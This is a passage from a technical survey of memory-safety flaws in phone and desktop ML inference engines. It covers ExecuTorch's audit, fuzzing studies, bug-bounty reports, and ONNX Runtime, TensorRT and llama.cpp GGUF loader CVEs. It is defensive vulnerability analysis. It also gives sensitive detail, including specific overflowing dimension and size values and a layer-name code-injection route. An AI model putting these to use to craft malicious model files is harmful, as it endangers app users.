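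Adding the 26 variants to the 42 findings would count some code twice, because some variants are in code that has its own findings, such as the disk loaders. At least one variant looks like a false alarm, since it adds floating-point numbers, which do not wrap. Several others are in example programs, but they still matter because app developers copy from examples.

The audit report includes a CodeQL query for unsafe bounds checks that ignores 64-bit arithmetic, on the grounds that overflow there is "much less likely in practice". An attacker can choose numbers close to the 64-bit limit, even though ordinary files are unlikely to contain them. On a 64-bit build, the query would miss the faulty sum in the disk loaders.

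### What the developers fixed

The consultants reviewed the developers' fixes from 27 to 29 April 2026, two months before delivering the final report. The developers had fixed 37 of the 42 findings, including seven of the eight high-severity findings and all 14 medium-severity ones. They had partly fixed three others, and two remained open.

After the developers corrected one high-severity problem, fuzzing the corrected code exposed the remaining one in the same area. The developers then disabled the affected feature, an older way of storing data, in open-source builds. At the time of the review it was still enabled in internal builds, though they planned to stop using it there too.

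The compiler warnings are also only partly fixed. Clang produced 944 warnings, mostly about conversions between signed and unsigned numbers or from 64 bits to 32. Cygan and colleagues expect most to be harmless, but a dangerous conversion is hard to spot among hundreds of harmless ones. The missing upper limit on working memory is the third partly fixed finding.

Both open findings are low-severity and concern the XNNPACK backend, where a malformed file can still crash or hang an app. The developers decided not to fix one of them because its cause is in the XNNPACK library, which is a separate project.

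During the fix review, the consultants examined individual changes and did not audit the whole system again. ExecuTorch's developers had meanwhile added a layer that checks programs as they load, and this code has not had the same scrutiny as the older code. Users get the fixes only when app developers adopt them, and OSTIF advises updating to the latest release.

### What the audit left out

The consultants examined the XNNPACK, Vulkan, CUDA and Cadence backends. They did not review the others in depth, including those for Core ML, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung, Arm's Ethos-U and Intel's OpenVINO. This is a large gap for phones, because ExecuTorch uses several of these unreviewed backends to reach phones' neural processors. The audit also left out the layers that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS. The consultants searched the kernels for known dangerous patterns but did not check every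 operator, and they gave little attention to the Python code that exports models.

The custom rules matched lines in unreviewed code for Arm, Qualcomm and Apple Metal hardware, which suggests that the same coding habits extend beyond the four reviewed backends. A match shows risky arithmetic, but someone would still have to establish whether a model file can trigger it.

The table of findings therefore does not rank the parts of ExecuTorch by safety. XNNPACK has ten findings largely because the fuzzer ran it and found nine of them, while Core ML has none because nobody examined it closely.

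Cygan and colleagues are "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered in the codebase". They base this professional judgement on the number of problems they found in limited time, and do not estimate how many remain. The later discovery of a second flaw behind a corrected one gives their view some support.

Only the bug with the doubled multiplication appears in the results of both fuzzing and CodeQL, which also suggests that more bugs remain. When two independent searches keep finding the same bugs, there are probably few left. The small overlap is weak evidence, however, because the methods covered different code and the consultants had little reason to record a known bug twice.

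### The loading flaws of 2025

ExecuTorch had already had similar problems. In August 2025, five months before the audit began, Meta disclosed four flaws in how the runtime loaded models:

- OSV's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) describes a heap buffer overflow. The patch changed one of ExecuTorch's built-in operators.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-54950* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds access. The patch changed several built-in operators.
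- OSV's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) covers a group of related buffer overflows. The patch changed the code that reads tensors from a model file.
- Averlon's *CVE-2025-54952*, a security company's copy of the fourth advisory, describes an integer overflow that made ExecuTorch allocate too little memory.

All four descriptions mention code execution only as a possibility. OSV also lists two flaws from the previous section, the misplaced objects as CVE-2025-30405 and the overlapping allocations as CVE-2025-30404. That makes at least six loading flaws before the audit, at least three of them integer overflows.

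The OSV database makes it hard to tell which apps these flaws affected. Its entries for the first three flaws above list no affected release later than a release candidate for version 0.2.0, although their descriptions cover all code before the fixes. A scanner that relied on the listed versions could miss an affected app.

The audit then found the same kinds of mistakes, sometimes in nearby code. The tensor size that wrapped to zero passed through one of the files that the patch for CVE-2025-54951 had changed. The developers had probably corrected the mistakes they knew about while similar arithmetic elsewhere remained unchecked, so this finding does not mean that the patch failed. The 12 further bounds checks that Semgrep found fit this explanation, as does the developers' later decision to check the whole program when it loads.

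The two sets of flaws show that fixing individual reported bugs had not eliminated these kinds of flaws by January 2026. They do not show that the developers kept making new mistakes, because the audit does not record when each flaw entered the code. Many may already have been there in August 2025. The consultants were also looking specifically for integer overflows and missing checks, so it is unsurprising that they found more.

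### Frequency and exploitability

The audit showed that a malformed .pte file could make ExecuTorch read and write the wrong memory. The consultants identified the faulty lines of code, in many cases produced a file that triggered the fault, and later checked the fixes.

The consultants searched where they expected trouble, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such flaws are in the rest of ExecuTorch, let alone in other runtimes. A runtime with no published findings may be safer, or experts may never have spent nine engineer-weeks examining it. A fair comparison would require auditors to apply the same methods and effort to several runtimes.

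There is even less evidence about whether the flaws can be exploited. Most of the published crash traces come from a Mac running test programs or ExecuTorch's sample program. The consultants did not test a finished phone app with the operating system's defenses and the app's own rules about which models it accepts. Some overflows matter mainly on 32-bit devices, and the consultants assessed these by reasoning about the code, not by testing on such a device.

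The severity ratings are judgements about what an attacker might achieve, so they do not fill this gap. They also depend on assumptions about how the software is used. For example, the low rating for the faulty sum in the in-memory loader rests on an assumption that would not hold for an app that downloads models and then loads them from memory.

To find out whether the native flaws allowed more than a crash, someone would have to try using them to take control of a real app running an affected version of ExecuTorch on a current phone. That can take weeks for a single flaw, and the consultants spent their time looking for more flaws instead.

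## Fuzzing and crafted-model tests of other phone and desktop engines

Few engines have had an audit as long as ExecuTorch's. For most of the others, evidence of memory-safety bugs comes from academic fuzzing, individual researchers who built malformed models, and developers' notes on their fixes.

### Four demonstrations from 2019

In the 2019 talk *Checking Defects in Deep Learning AI Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues showed four ways a bad model could harm the software that used it. Phone chip makers had by then developed their own model formats and tools to convert ordinary models into them, and some of the problems started in those tools.

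Qualcomm's engine for its phone chips, SNPE, came with a converter for models from Caffe, a training framework that stores a model's dimensions as text. Li and colleagues set one dimension to 4,294,967,296 (2³²). The converter kept only the lowest 32 bits, which are all zero, and produced a model with an input of 0 × 3 × 227 × 227 without any warning. The app crashed when it ran the model. The engine on the phone has to reject a zero dimension even if the converter is fixed, because an attacker could put the zero straight into the converted file.

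ncnn, Tencent's phone engine, crashed when given a circular graph. One of ncnn's tools replaces the names of layers, and of the data passing between them, with numbers. The engine did not check whether a layer's input and output had the same number. Such a layer needs its own result before it can start, so ncnn kept calling the same function until it used up the stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls.

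Xiaomi's MACE turned each model into C++ source code and compiled it into a library for the app. The converter copied layer names into that source code, so an attacker could hide program code in a layer's name. When the demonstration app loaded such a model, it gave the attacker a remote shell, which let them type commands on the phone. The attack achieved full code execution without corrupting memory, so the flaw is more like the one involving pickle files in ExecuTorch's developer tools than a buffer overflow. It required a developer to convert the attacker's model and put the result in an app.

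Li and colleagues did not name the chip maker in the fourth case. Its model files contained the actual memory addresses of the model's input and output. Most loaders add an offset from the file to a starting address that the loader sets, but this one used the addresses directly from the file, and nothing checked that they belonged to the program using them. In the demonstration, data leaked between two containers, which are supposed to isolate programs on the same machine, and other data overwrote a model's output.

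These engines had some protection. Li and colleagues found more than 30 built-in rules, such as a ban on zero dimensions, across several frameworks, including SNPE, MACE and Intel's tools, and collected them for their own model checker. But each engine enforced only its own rules. App developers could also make an attack easier. One app downloaded its face models into the phone's shared storage, where another app with storage permission could have replaced them.

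### Generating whole models to test MNN

A fuzzer that alters the bytes of a model file mostly tests the loader, because the loader rejects most of the altered files. Luo, Chai and colleagues (2020) wanted to test the code that runs after loading, so in *Graph-based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engines* they generated complete, valid models. They tested MNN, Alibaba's engine for phones and other devices.

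The generator starts with a random graph and turns each node into one of 50 operators or one of three small groups of operators, with the right number of inputs for that node. It then works out compatible tensor shapes and operator settings. If an addition would receive two tensors of different shapes, for example, the generator first pads or slices one of them. It adds variety with six kinds of mutation, which add or remove connections, duplicate or remove operators, and change the input's shape or an operator's settings.

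TensorFlow runs the finished model, and its output serves as the correct answer. MNN's converter then translates the model, and MNN runs the translated version. The model passes if fewer than 0.1% of MNN's output numbers differ from TensorFlow's by more than 0.1%.

The fuzzer also keeps track of how much variety it has tried. For each operator it calculates five percentages. They measure whether the operator has appeared at all, how many of its permitted numbers of inputs and of outputs have appeared, how many different operators have followed it, and how many combinations of shapes and settings it has had. The operator's coverage is the average of the five. In a small worked example by Luo and colleagues, convolution scores:

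(100 + 100 + 66.7 + 33.3 + 20) ÷ 5 = 64%

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, helps choose which operators to combine next. It gives each option a score:

score = v/n + e × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the fuzzer has tried the option, v is the option's count of successes, N is the number of times the fuzzer has tried the option's parent in the search tree, and e is a constant set to 1/√2. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours those rarely tried.

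Luo and colleagues found more than 40 distinct failures in MNN 1.0.2 using about 1,000 models of up to 30 blocks each. Tree search found an average of 31.9 distinct failures in runs of 400 ten-block models, compared with 20.1 for random choice. Random choice produced more failures in total, but most were repeats.

Luo and colleagues describe 12 MNN failures individually, four crashes and eight wrong results, but give no such split for all the failures they found. Two of the four crashes happened in the converter, which normally runs on a developer's computer, and two in the engine itself.

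The engine crashes are the most relevant to memory safety. Their error messages, "invalid next size" and "double free or corruption", come from the C library's allocator, which prints them when it detects damage to its own records or when a program frees the same memory twice. MNN had therefore already misused the heap while running ordinary models not designed to cause harm. It is unknown whether an attacker could have exploited either fault.

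Luo and colleagues also ran some models on an Honor X10 phone. In one experiment with 100 variants of the three operator groups, every model passed on a PC processor, but only 45.2% passed on the phone. Most of the phone failures were wrong results. Engines often have separate, hand-tuned kernels for phone processors, so testing on a PC can miss faults that occur only on phones.

This kind of fuzzing can miss memory errors for two reasons. Every model is valid and goes through MNN's own converter, so the engine never receives a file with a false length or offset. A test also fails only if something crashes or the output changes, so an overrun into unused memory would go undetected. The results describe a version of MNN that is now six years old.

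### Fuzzing one operator at a time

Other fuzzers skip the model and call a single kernel with unusual arguments. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) tests TensorFlow and PyTorch this way. It finds the kernels in the source code and runs the frameworks' own test suites. Whenever a test reaches a kernel, IvySyn calls that kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. C++ declares the type of every argument, so IvySyn can supply a tensor, a number or a list as required, using awkward values such as zeros, empty shapes and very large numbers. For each crash, it tries to write a short Python program that triggers the same fault through the framework's public interface.

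IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 kernels, crashed 184 of them and wrote Python programs that reproduced the crashes for 135. The frameworks' developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVEs. Of these, 22 were for aborts, in which the program stops itself because an internal check has failed, and 17 were for segmentation faults, in which the operating system stops a program that has used an invalid address.

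Christou and colleagues also analysed what an attacker could do with the crashes. Of the 135 Python programs, 56 caused aborts, 20 caused arithmetic errors such as division by zero, and 59 caused segmentation faults. AddressSanitizer could analyse 55 of the segmentation faults. In 28 of these, the kernel had followed a null pointer (a pointer to address zero), which normally only crashes the program. The other 27, a fifth of the 135, might help an attacker to read or change memory, but only five of them were writes.

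Most random arguments fail a kernel's validity checks, so they never test the rest of its code. For example, a kernel may require a list's length to match the value of another argument. *ConFL* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extracted 1,519 such rules from TensorFlow's source code and generated inputs that obeyed them while still using extreme values. With 10,000 inputs for each of 1,266 operators, about 28% of ConFL's inputs passed the argument checks, compared with about 5% for Atheris, Google's general-purpose Python fuzzer.

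ConFL found 84 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, all of which received CVEs. Three were rated critical and 13 high. The most common types included out-of-bounds accesses, null pointers, integer overflows and use-after-free errors. Liu and colleagues traced the causes to shapes with a zero or very large dimension, tensors of the wrong type, and values that were zero, negative or very large. One operator for building decision trees took a range of row numbers from its arguments and never compared it with the size of its data table. Large numbers made it read far outside the table, even though every argument had passed the operator's checks. ConFL also found three out-of-bounds accesses in PyTorch and four flaws in PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework.

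Neither tool says much about graphics chips, where a kernel runs as thousands of threads that typically handle one element each. The program has to start the right number of threads, and every thread has to check that its element exists. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, tested this code in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. They wrote down the rules that link an operator's settings to the size of its output. For convolution, the main one is:

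H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) ÷ S + 1

H_in and H_out are the heights of the input and output, P is the padding added at the edges, K is the size of the filter, D is the spacing between the filter's elements and S is the step between its positions. An input height of 128 with P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1 gives an output height of 126. GPU-Fuzz uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of equations, to generate valid settings. It then forbids some of the values already used, which pushes the solver towards combinations a human tester would be unlikely to try. Nvidia's memory checker monitors each run.

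GPU-Fuzz found 13 bugs, seven of them invalid memory accesses. Five of the seven caused no error message, so a user would have seen at most a strange result. When Li, Lu and colleagues published their results, developers had fixed one bug and confirmed 11 others. The bugs usually came from a miscalculated number of threads or a faulty bounds check.

The same team compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole networks, much as the MNN test did. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith reported about 296 bugs per run, nearly all of them numerical mismatches and none a memory error. GPU-Fuzz reported about 106 per run, including 26 memory errors. These totals must include many repeats, since GPU-Fuzz found only 13 different bugs across three frameworks. Generated networks can still trigger memory errors, as the heap corruption in MNN shows.

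### How much of that code runs on phones and PCs

TensorFlow and PyTorch are mainly tools for training models and running them on servers, so only some of their flaws carry over to phones. LiteRT grew out of TensorFlow but has its own kernels. A flaw in a TensorFlow kernel affects a LiteRT app only if LiteRT's version has the same mistake, or if the developer has added TensorFlow's kernels to the app to supply missing operators. Some of the flawed operators would not be used on a phone because they are for training. These include the decision-tree operator above and another of ConFL's examples, which calculates gradients.

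PyTorch Mobile ran PyTorch's own kernels on phones. Its successor, ExecuTorch, has separate kernels but borrows some supporting code from PyTorch, such as the header for overflow-checked arithmetic. Many desktop image-generation programs run PyTorch itself, so GPU-Fuzz's results are relevant to them on computers with Nvidia cards. The tests used an H100, which is a server card, but PyTorch compiles much of the same source code for desktop cards. Phones do not run Nvidia's CUDA code.

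A kernel that crashes when a Python program calls it directly may also be harder to reach from a model file. The file can choose the operator and its settings, but the loader may reject that combination before the kernel runs. Operator fuzzing is therefore better evidence about the mistakes programmers make in this kind of code than about any particular phone. Some of those mistakes recur in unrelated projects. For example, one of GPU-Fuzz's bugs came from storing a 64-bit count in 32 bits, as Qualcomm's converter had done in 2019.

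### Bug-bounty reports from 2026

In 2026, researchers posted reports on Hugging Face about vulnerabilities in several phone engines. Some had also submitted theirs to huntr, a platform that pays for vulnerabilities in AI software. Payment gives people a reason to look for such flaws, but also to make them sound serious. Anyone can post a report, so the tests behind it matter more than its stated severity. A test of the real engine is much stronger evidence than a test of a few copied lines, which may lack a check that the engine makes earlier.

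The table covers four reports of flaws that the engines' maintainers have not publicly confirmed or fixed, so it gives only the class of each flaw.

| Engine | Class of flaw | Code that the reporter ran |
|---|---|---|
| MNN | out-of-bounds write on the heap | official package for the crash; extracted code for the memory trace |
| mllm | out-of-bounds read; out-of-bounds write on the heap | real library, with a substitute allocator for the write |
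| Arm NN | out-of-bounds write on the heap | model parser, through its public loading function |
| LiteRT | integer overflow leading to an out-of-bounds read | self-contained test program |

*MNN … heap OOB write (CWE-787)* reports the most convincing crash. It tested MNN's official 3.6.0 Python package with two almost identical models. The normal model loaded and the malformed one crashed the program, so the malformed part very probably caused the crash. The crash does not show whether the program was reading or writing at the time, but the source code and an AddressSanitizer run on code extracted from MNN make a write likely. A trace from the complete engine would settle the question.

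mllm is an open-source engine that runs language models on phones. For *PoC*, the reporter built the library from its July 2026 source code with AddressSanitizer switched on, and a malformed file crashed it on its default loading path. The out-of-bounds write needed a change to the test. mllm normally keeps its tensors in one large pool, which hides such overruns from AddressSanitizer, so the reporter replaced the allocator with a plain one.

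That was a reasonable way to expose the bug, and the write would also happen with the normal allocator. But the replacement allocator changes what lies next to the buffer, so the reporter's suggestion that an attacker could go on to take control of the app needs a separate test. The write-up is also inconsistent about the length of the overrun, giving both 1,048,576 and 261,840 bytes.

Arm NN is Arm's engine for its processors, and it can load .tflite files. Orionix's *ArmNN TFLite parser* reports only a crash and damage to neighbouring memory, and states that the test did not show remote code execution. It withholds the technical details until Arm releases a fix, which protects users but prevents anyone else from checking the result. The method is plausible. Orionix studied Arm's recent security fixes and found a check that the developers had added to one operator but not to a closely related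 one. The consultants who audited ExecuTorch found many of their extra cases in a similar way, by searching for bugs related to known ones.

The LiteRT report is the weakest of the four. For *TFLite (.tflite)*, the reporter wrote a small program that imitates the relevant calculation and ran AddressSanitizer on it. The overflow occurs in that program, but establishing a flaw in LiteRT would require loading a malformed file with LiteRT itself.

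A report with weak evidence can still be right. Another weakly supported report, *ONNX Runtime Resize Op*, described a heap buffer overflow in version 1.23.2 of ONNX Runtime, in an operator that resizes tensors. Microsoft's developers fixed an out-of-bounds access in the same operator in version 1.24.3, and it was probably the same flaw.

### Confirmed flaws in ONNX Runtime

ONNX Runtime has the fullest record of confirmed flaws among the engines in this section because its developers list security fixes in their release notes. Almost every release from February to May 2026 included such fixes.

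ONNX Runtime 1.24.2, released in February, fixed an operator that selects elements of a tensor by position. According to the developers, the operator did not reject negative positions, so a position of −10 made it read memory before the tensor and return it in the result. In their example, the bad position arrives as ordinary input data, and the model file can be harmless. The operator now returns an error for such positions.

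In March, ONNX Runtime 1.24.3 fixed four more out-of-bounds accesses. One was in the resizing operator. The others involved an integer truncated to a shorter type, an unchecked index in an operator that crops regions of an image, and malformed LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes to a model's weights. People share adapters as freely as models, so an app that checks its models carefully can still receive a malformed adapter.

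The notes for ONNX Runtime's April release, 1.25.0, have a much longer list, with 21 security entries, mostly about bounds checks and size calculations in individual operators. They include the check on tensor data sizes that adrianlizarraga proposed. Only one entry has a CVE number, and it concerns a JavaScript package that the project uses. The notes give no CVE numbers for fixes to the runtime's own native code, so a company that relies on CVE alerts to decide when to update could easily miss those fixes.

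Most of these flaws need the app to run the model. ONNX Runtime's *Fix heap OOB write in EmbedLayerNormalizationShapeInference* describes one that needed only loading. While loading a model, the runtime works out the shape of every operator's output. For one operator it could write the shape of a third output when the model had declared only two, which put the data past the end of a list. The developers replaced the faulty condition with a simple one:

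number of outputs > 2

ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, released in May, included more security fixes. One was for an out-of-bounds write caused by a bad index in the attention operator, which language models use heavily, and another was for an out-of-bounds read in recurrent networks. A language model wrote the release notes from the project's change history, and the developers checked only the list of contributors, so individual entries may be wrong. The notes for version 1.29.0, released in August, also have a section of security fixes.

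As with the ExecuTorch audit, the length of the list depends partly on how hard people looked for flaws. The fixes confirm that ordinary operators in a widely used runtime were missing checks in 2026. A one-line entry in a release note rarely has enough detail to show whether an attacker could have done more than cause a crash, and the notes contain no reports of attacks using these flaws.

### Backends, drivers and related engines

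Windows ML, Microsoft's system for running models on PCs, uses ONNX Runtime, so flaws in the shared code can affect apps that use Windows ML. Among other fixes in April, the developers corrected an overflow in the backend code that prepares data for DirectML, Microsoft's library for graphics chips, and a use-after-free in the backend for Qualcomm's neural processors. They also removed the Arm NN backend, without giving a security reason, and advised its users to switch to the CPU backend or Qualcomm's.

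Backend code runs inside the app, while the driver that controls a phone's neural processor is separate software, usually with much wider access to the device. Chip makers and phone makers announce driver flaws in their own security bulletins, and Apple announces Core ML flaws in the notes to its system updates. ONNX Runtime's fixes don't show how safe Core ML or those drivers are.

Nvidia's TensorRT, an engine for the company's graphics chips on PCs and servers, had two confirmed flaws in the code that reads ONNX files. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, published advisories on both on 24 August 2026, after Nvidia had issued updates. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a parser that copied data into a fixed-size buffer without properly checking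 the data's length. *NVIDIA TensorRT ONNX File Parsing Improper Validation of Array Index* (2026) describes a write past the end of an array in the code for an operator that cuts out part of a tensor. Zero Day Initiative had told Nvidia about the array flaw in April.

Both advisories state that an attacker could execute code, a stronger claim than ONNX Runtime's developers make for most of their fixes. The advisories describe the attack as remote, but the victim still has to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. Neither description includes a demonstration, so the evidence for code execution is weaker than the evidence for the invalid writes.

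Engines that read the same format can also share a flaw through a common library. *CVE-2026-14647* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an out-of-bounds read in the ONNX project's library, in the code that works out the shapes of convolution and pooling operators. The flaw affects versions up to 1.21.x, and a patch is available. Its severity is low, at 2.1 on the newest CVSS scale and 4.3 on the previous one. ONNX Runtime 1.25.0, the release with 21 security entries, moved to version 1.21.0 of the library, an affected version. An app can therefore have all of that release's fixes and still contain a flawed copy of the library. This does not establish whether a model could reach the faulty function through ONNX Runtime.

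## Disclosed flaws in the llama.cpp model loader

Since January 2024, researchers have described flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF loader in much more detail than ONNX Runtime's release notes, which often give a security fix a single line. The llama.cpp reports show that new flaws kept appearing in the code that calculates how much memory a model needs, even after the developers had fixed earlier ones.

### January 2024: unchecked counts and lengths

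Archibald, writing for the data company Databricks, reported six flaws in the loader on 23 January 2024. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported five on 29 January, the day the developers merged their patches. Archibald had reviewed the patches on 28 January, so the developers must have written them before Talos made contact. Talos received no reply, but confirmed that the patches fixed its five flaws and published its reports on 26 February.

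Most of the flaws were products that wrapped. The loader multiplied a count from the file by the size of one record to decide how much memory to reserve, then filled the buffer using the original count. In Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_kv heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), the count is the number of metadata entries, and each record takes 48 bytes. In Talos' *CVE-2024-21825*, it is the number of strings in an array, and each record takes 16 bytes:

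2⁶⁰ strings × 16 bytes = 2⁶⁴ bytes, which the program stores as 0

Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes a flaw with no integer overflow. The loader kept each tensor's dimensions in an array with four places, but read as many dimensions as the file declared. The missing check was simply:

number of dimensions ≤ 4

The sixth flaw Archibald disclosed has no CVE number. The loader used an array's element-type code to look up the element size in a table without checking that the code was within the table's range. An out-of-range code could therefore produce a meaningless size, which the loader then used to reserve memory.

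The table matches the two sets of reports.

| Field the loader trusted | Databricks | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| number of metadata entries | CVE-2024-25664 | CVE-2024-23605 |
| length of a string | CVE-2024-25665 | CVE-2024-23496 |
| number of tensors | CVE-2024-25666 | CVE-2024-21836 |
| number of strings in an array | CVE-2024-25668 | CVE-2024-21825 |
| number of elements in other arrays | CVE-2024-25667 | not reported |
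| number of dimensions | not in the article | CVE-2024-21802 |
| element type of an array | no CVE number | not reported |

Ten CVE numbers therefore cover only six flaws. Talos says Databricks had also reported the dimension flaw, although Archibald's article does not describe that flaw.

The evidence for memory corruption is strong. Talos tested llama.cpp's own command-line program with AddressSanitizer, which stopped it at an invalid write in all five cases. In the string test, the program tried to write 23 bytes into a one-byte buffer. Copying could end when the file ran out of data, so an overrun could be short enough to leave the program running with damaged memory. Archibald considered the overflows "fairly easy to exploit", but the test in his article ended when the allocator detected the damage and stopped the program. Neither team published a demonstration of code execution.

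Archibald also warned that the loader made almost no bounds checks and that many other memory requests relied on unchecked numbers from the file.

### 2025: the sum of the tensor sizes

OSV's *CVE-2025-49847*, published in June 2025, describes a buffer overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. A helper function used the length of a vocabulary entry without checking that it was safe. The function handles strings the parser has already accepted, so it needed its own check. The developers fixed the flaw in build b5662.

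CVE-2025-53630, published on 10 July, was in the parser itself. To find out how much tensor data a file contains, the loader calculates each tensor's size, rounds it up to the file's alignment and adds it to a running total. That addition could wrap. Suppose a file declares two very large tensors:

first tensor = 2⁶³ bytes  
second tensor = 2⁶³ + 1,024 bytes  
total = 2⁶⁴ + 1,024 bytes, which the program stores as 1,024

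The loader would reserve 1,024 bytes for the data and then place the second tensor 2⁶³ bytes after the start of that buffer. It checked each tensor's offset only against the running total. When it reached the second tensor, the total was still 2⁶³, so the offset passed the check. The total wrapped only afterwards, when the loader added the second tensor's size.

According to t1b4n3's *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2025-53630*, a program is exposed to this flaw only if it asks the loader to reserve memory for the tensor data. The original test used one of llama.cpp's example programs, which does this, and the program crashed on an invalid read. llama.cpp normally maps a model's weights from disk instead, so an ordinary chat app may never reach the faulty code. t1b4n3 was still working on an exploit when the analysis was published, so the analysis does not show that the flaw allows code execution.

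Lin's *Exploit for CVE-2025-53630* describes the fix, a small patch that checks whether the running total would exceed the largest value its integer type can hold.

### 2026: the steps before and after the sum

On 12 March 2026, llama.cpp's developers disclosed another overflow in the same function, CVE-2026-27940. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), the flaw bypasses the 2025 fix, which "overlooked some areas".

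The advisory's title, as given by GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, identifies the overlooked calculation as `mem_size`. This is the size of the whole block of memory that the loader reserves. The block holds the loader's own records of the tensors as well as their data, so the loader adds the size of the records to the data total. The 2025 check covered the data total but not this later addition. With round numbers:

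tensor data = 2⁶⁴ − 512 bytes, which passes the 2025 check  
records = 1,024 bytes  
whole block = 2⁶⁴ + 512 bytes, which the program stores as 512

According to NVD's entry, the resulting overrun is at least 528 bytes, and the attacker controls every byte of it. The invalid write happens when the loader reads tensor data into the block, so this flaw, too, probably affects only programs that load the data instead of mapping it. Build b8146 contains the fix.

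Six days later, the developers published an advisory on an error earlier in the calculation. ggml-org's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) describes CVE-2026-33298, a flaw in the function that calculates the size of a single tensor. The function adds up the distance in bytes from the first element to the last, one dimension at a time, and then allows for the last element itself. The advisory's example is a tensor of four-byte numbers with dimensions 1,024, 1,024 and 2⁴² + 1:

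one element: 4 bytes  
first dimension: 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 bytes  
second dimension: 1,023 × 4,096 = 4,190,208 bytes  
third dimension: 2⁴² × 2²² = 2⁶⁴ bytes, which the program stores as 0  
result: 4,194,304 bytes, or about 4 MB

The correct size is 2⁶⁴ bytes larger, or about 18 exabytes. The loader checked that the number of elements fitted in a signed 64-bit integer, but this tensor passes because it has only 2⁶² + 2²⁰ elements. As in the ExecuTorch example, only the size in bytes overflows.

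Build b7824 contains the fix. llama.cpp numbers its builds in order, so the developers fixed this flaw before CVE-2026-27940 even though they disclosed it later. The advisory lists only builds before b7437 as affected, while the CVE text reproduced by Intruder, a security company, covers every build before b7824. It is safest to treat builds b7437 through b7823 as vulnerable.

### Why one check was not enough

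The loader works out how much memory to reserve in several steps, and each step uses the result of the previous one.

| What the loader calculates | Flaw at this step | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| number of elements in a tensor | none of the three | the loader already checked this number |
| bytes in a tensor | CVE-2026-33298 | b7824 |
| bytes in all tensors together | CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 |
| bytes for tensors and records | CVE-2026-27940 | b8146 |

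The 2025 fix protected only the third calculation, the one in the bug report, but the loader calculated closely related sizes before and after it. If a tensor's size had already wrapped to 4 MB, the check on the running total accepted it as an ordinary number. If the total was just below the limit, it passed the check and wrapped at the next addition.

The `mem_size` error probably predates the 2025 fix to the sum next to it. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) lists builds from b1046 onwards as affected, and the same database lists a much later build, b5854, as the fix for CVE-2025-53630. The conclusion assumes that the affected range is correct.

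A loader can catch some of these errors by comparing the declared sizes with the length of the file. No ordinary model file contains 2⁶³ bytes, so this check would reject the tensors in the 2025 example. But it would not detect a tensor size that had already wrapped to 4 MB, because a real file can be that long. The loader therefore has to detect overflow when it calculates each tensor's size. The ggml-org advisory recommends using arithmetic functions that report overflow and checking that the tensor's total size in bytes, not just its number of elements, fits within the limit.

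Completely repairing the GGUF parser would not fix similar code elsewhere in llama.cpp. Averlon's *CVE-2026-43629* describes a missing overflow check in the code that restores a saved conversation state. The flaw affects builds up to b9058, which is later than all the fixes in the table. An attacker needs write access to the folder where llama.cpp keeps these state files, so getting a user to download a malicious model would not be enough.

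### An unconfirmed report from May 2026

Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to the public oss-security mailing list on 15 May 2026, describes six more possible flaws in GGUF parsers, rating one critical, two high severity and three medium. The claims involve an out-of-bounds read, excessive memory use, number conversions and division by zero. Some concern a separate Python GGUF reader that most chat apps do not use to run models.

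The post credits an automated code audit by Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research. It includes short sample programs but no crash log or AddressSanitizer trace, so it is much weaker evidence than the Talos reports. For the critical claim, the post explains how a bad value could send the loader to the wrong position in the file. Reading past the end of a file normally returns no data, so a memory error would also require the program to ignore the failed read or use the wrong position to access memory.

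Several of the claims are also weaker than their headings. By the post's own account, the C++ parser already limits some memory requests based on how much of the file is left to read, rejects some unknown types and partly handles the division by zero. These checks may still be incomplete, but a researcher would need to run the affected code to show that.

The timeline in the Openwall post gives the same date for discovery and publication, so the maintainers had little or no time to confirm the findings or prepare fixes. The severity ratings are therefore the reporter's own, and the six reported flaws should not be counted as confirmed vulnerabilities.

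### What the cases can establish

The confirmed cases show that GGUF files could make llama.cpp access the wrong memory, and similar errors appeared again after fixes. The evidence for code execution is weaker. Talos states that its flaws "can lead to code execution", while the ggml-org advisory describes code execution as a potential result. Neither source includes a working attack, and a wrapped size does not always give an attacker a useful write. In the 2025 example, the second tensor's address is so far away that the program is likely to crash immediately.

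The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its own assessment to many CVE records. It rated the technical impact of CVE-2025-53630 as partial and that of CVE-2026-27940 as total (GCVE, 2025). For each, CISA recorded a proof of concept, which is a public demonstration of the flaw. Such a demonstration may only crash a test program, so the label is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

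Even these labels can differ between very similar cases. GCVE (2024) lists a proof of concept for the flaw involving the number of dimensions, but Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-21836* lists none for the flaw involving the number of tensors. Talos had published the same kind of AddressSanitizer trace for both flaws.

The reports also cannot show how common such flaws are in the rest of the code. The overlap in 2024 might have suggested that few remained. Databricks described six flaws and Talos five, with four in common. A standard formula for estimating a total from two independent searches gives:

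6 × 5 ÷ 4 = 7.5 flaws

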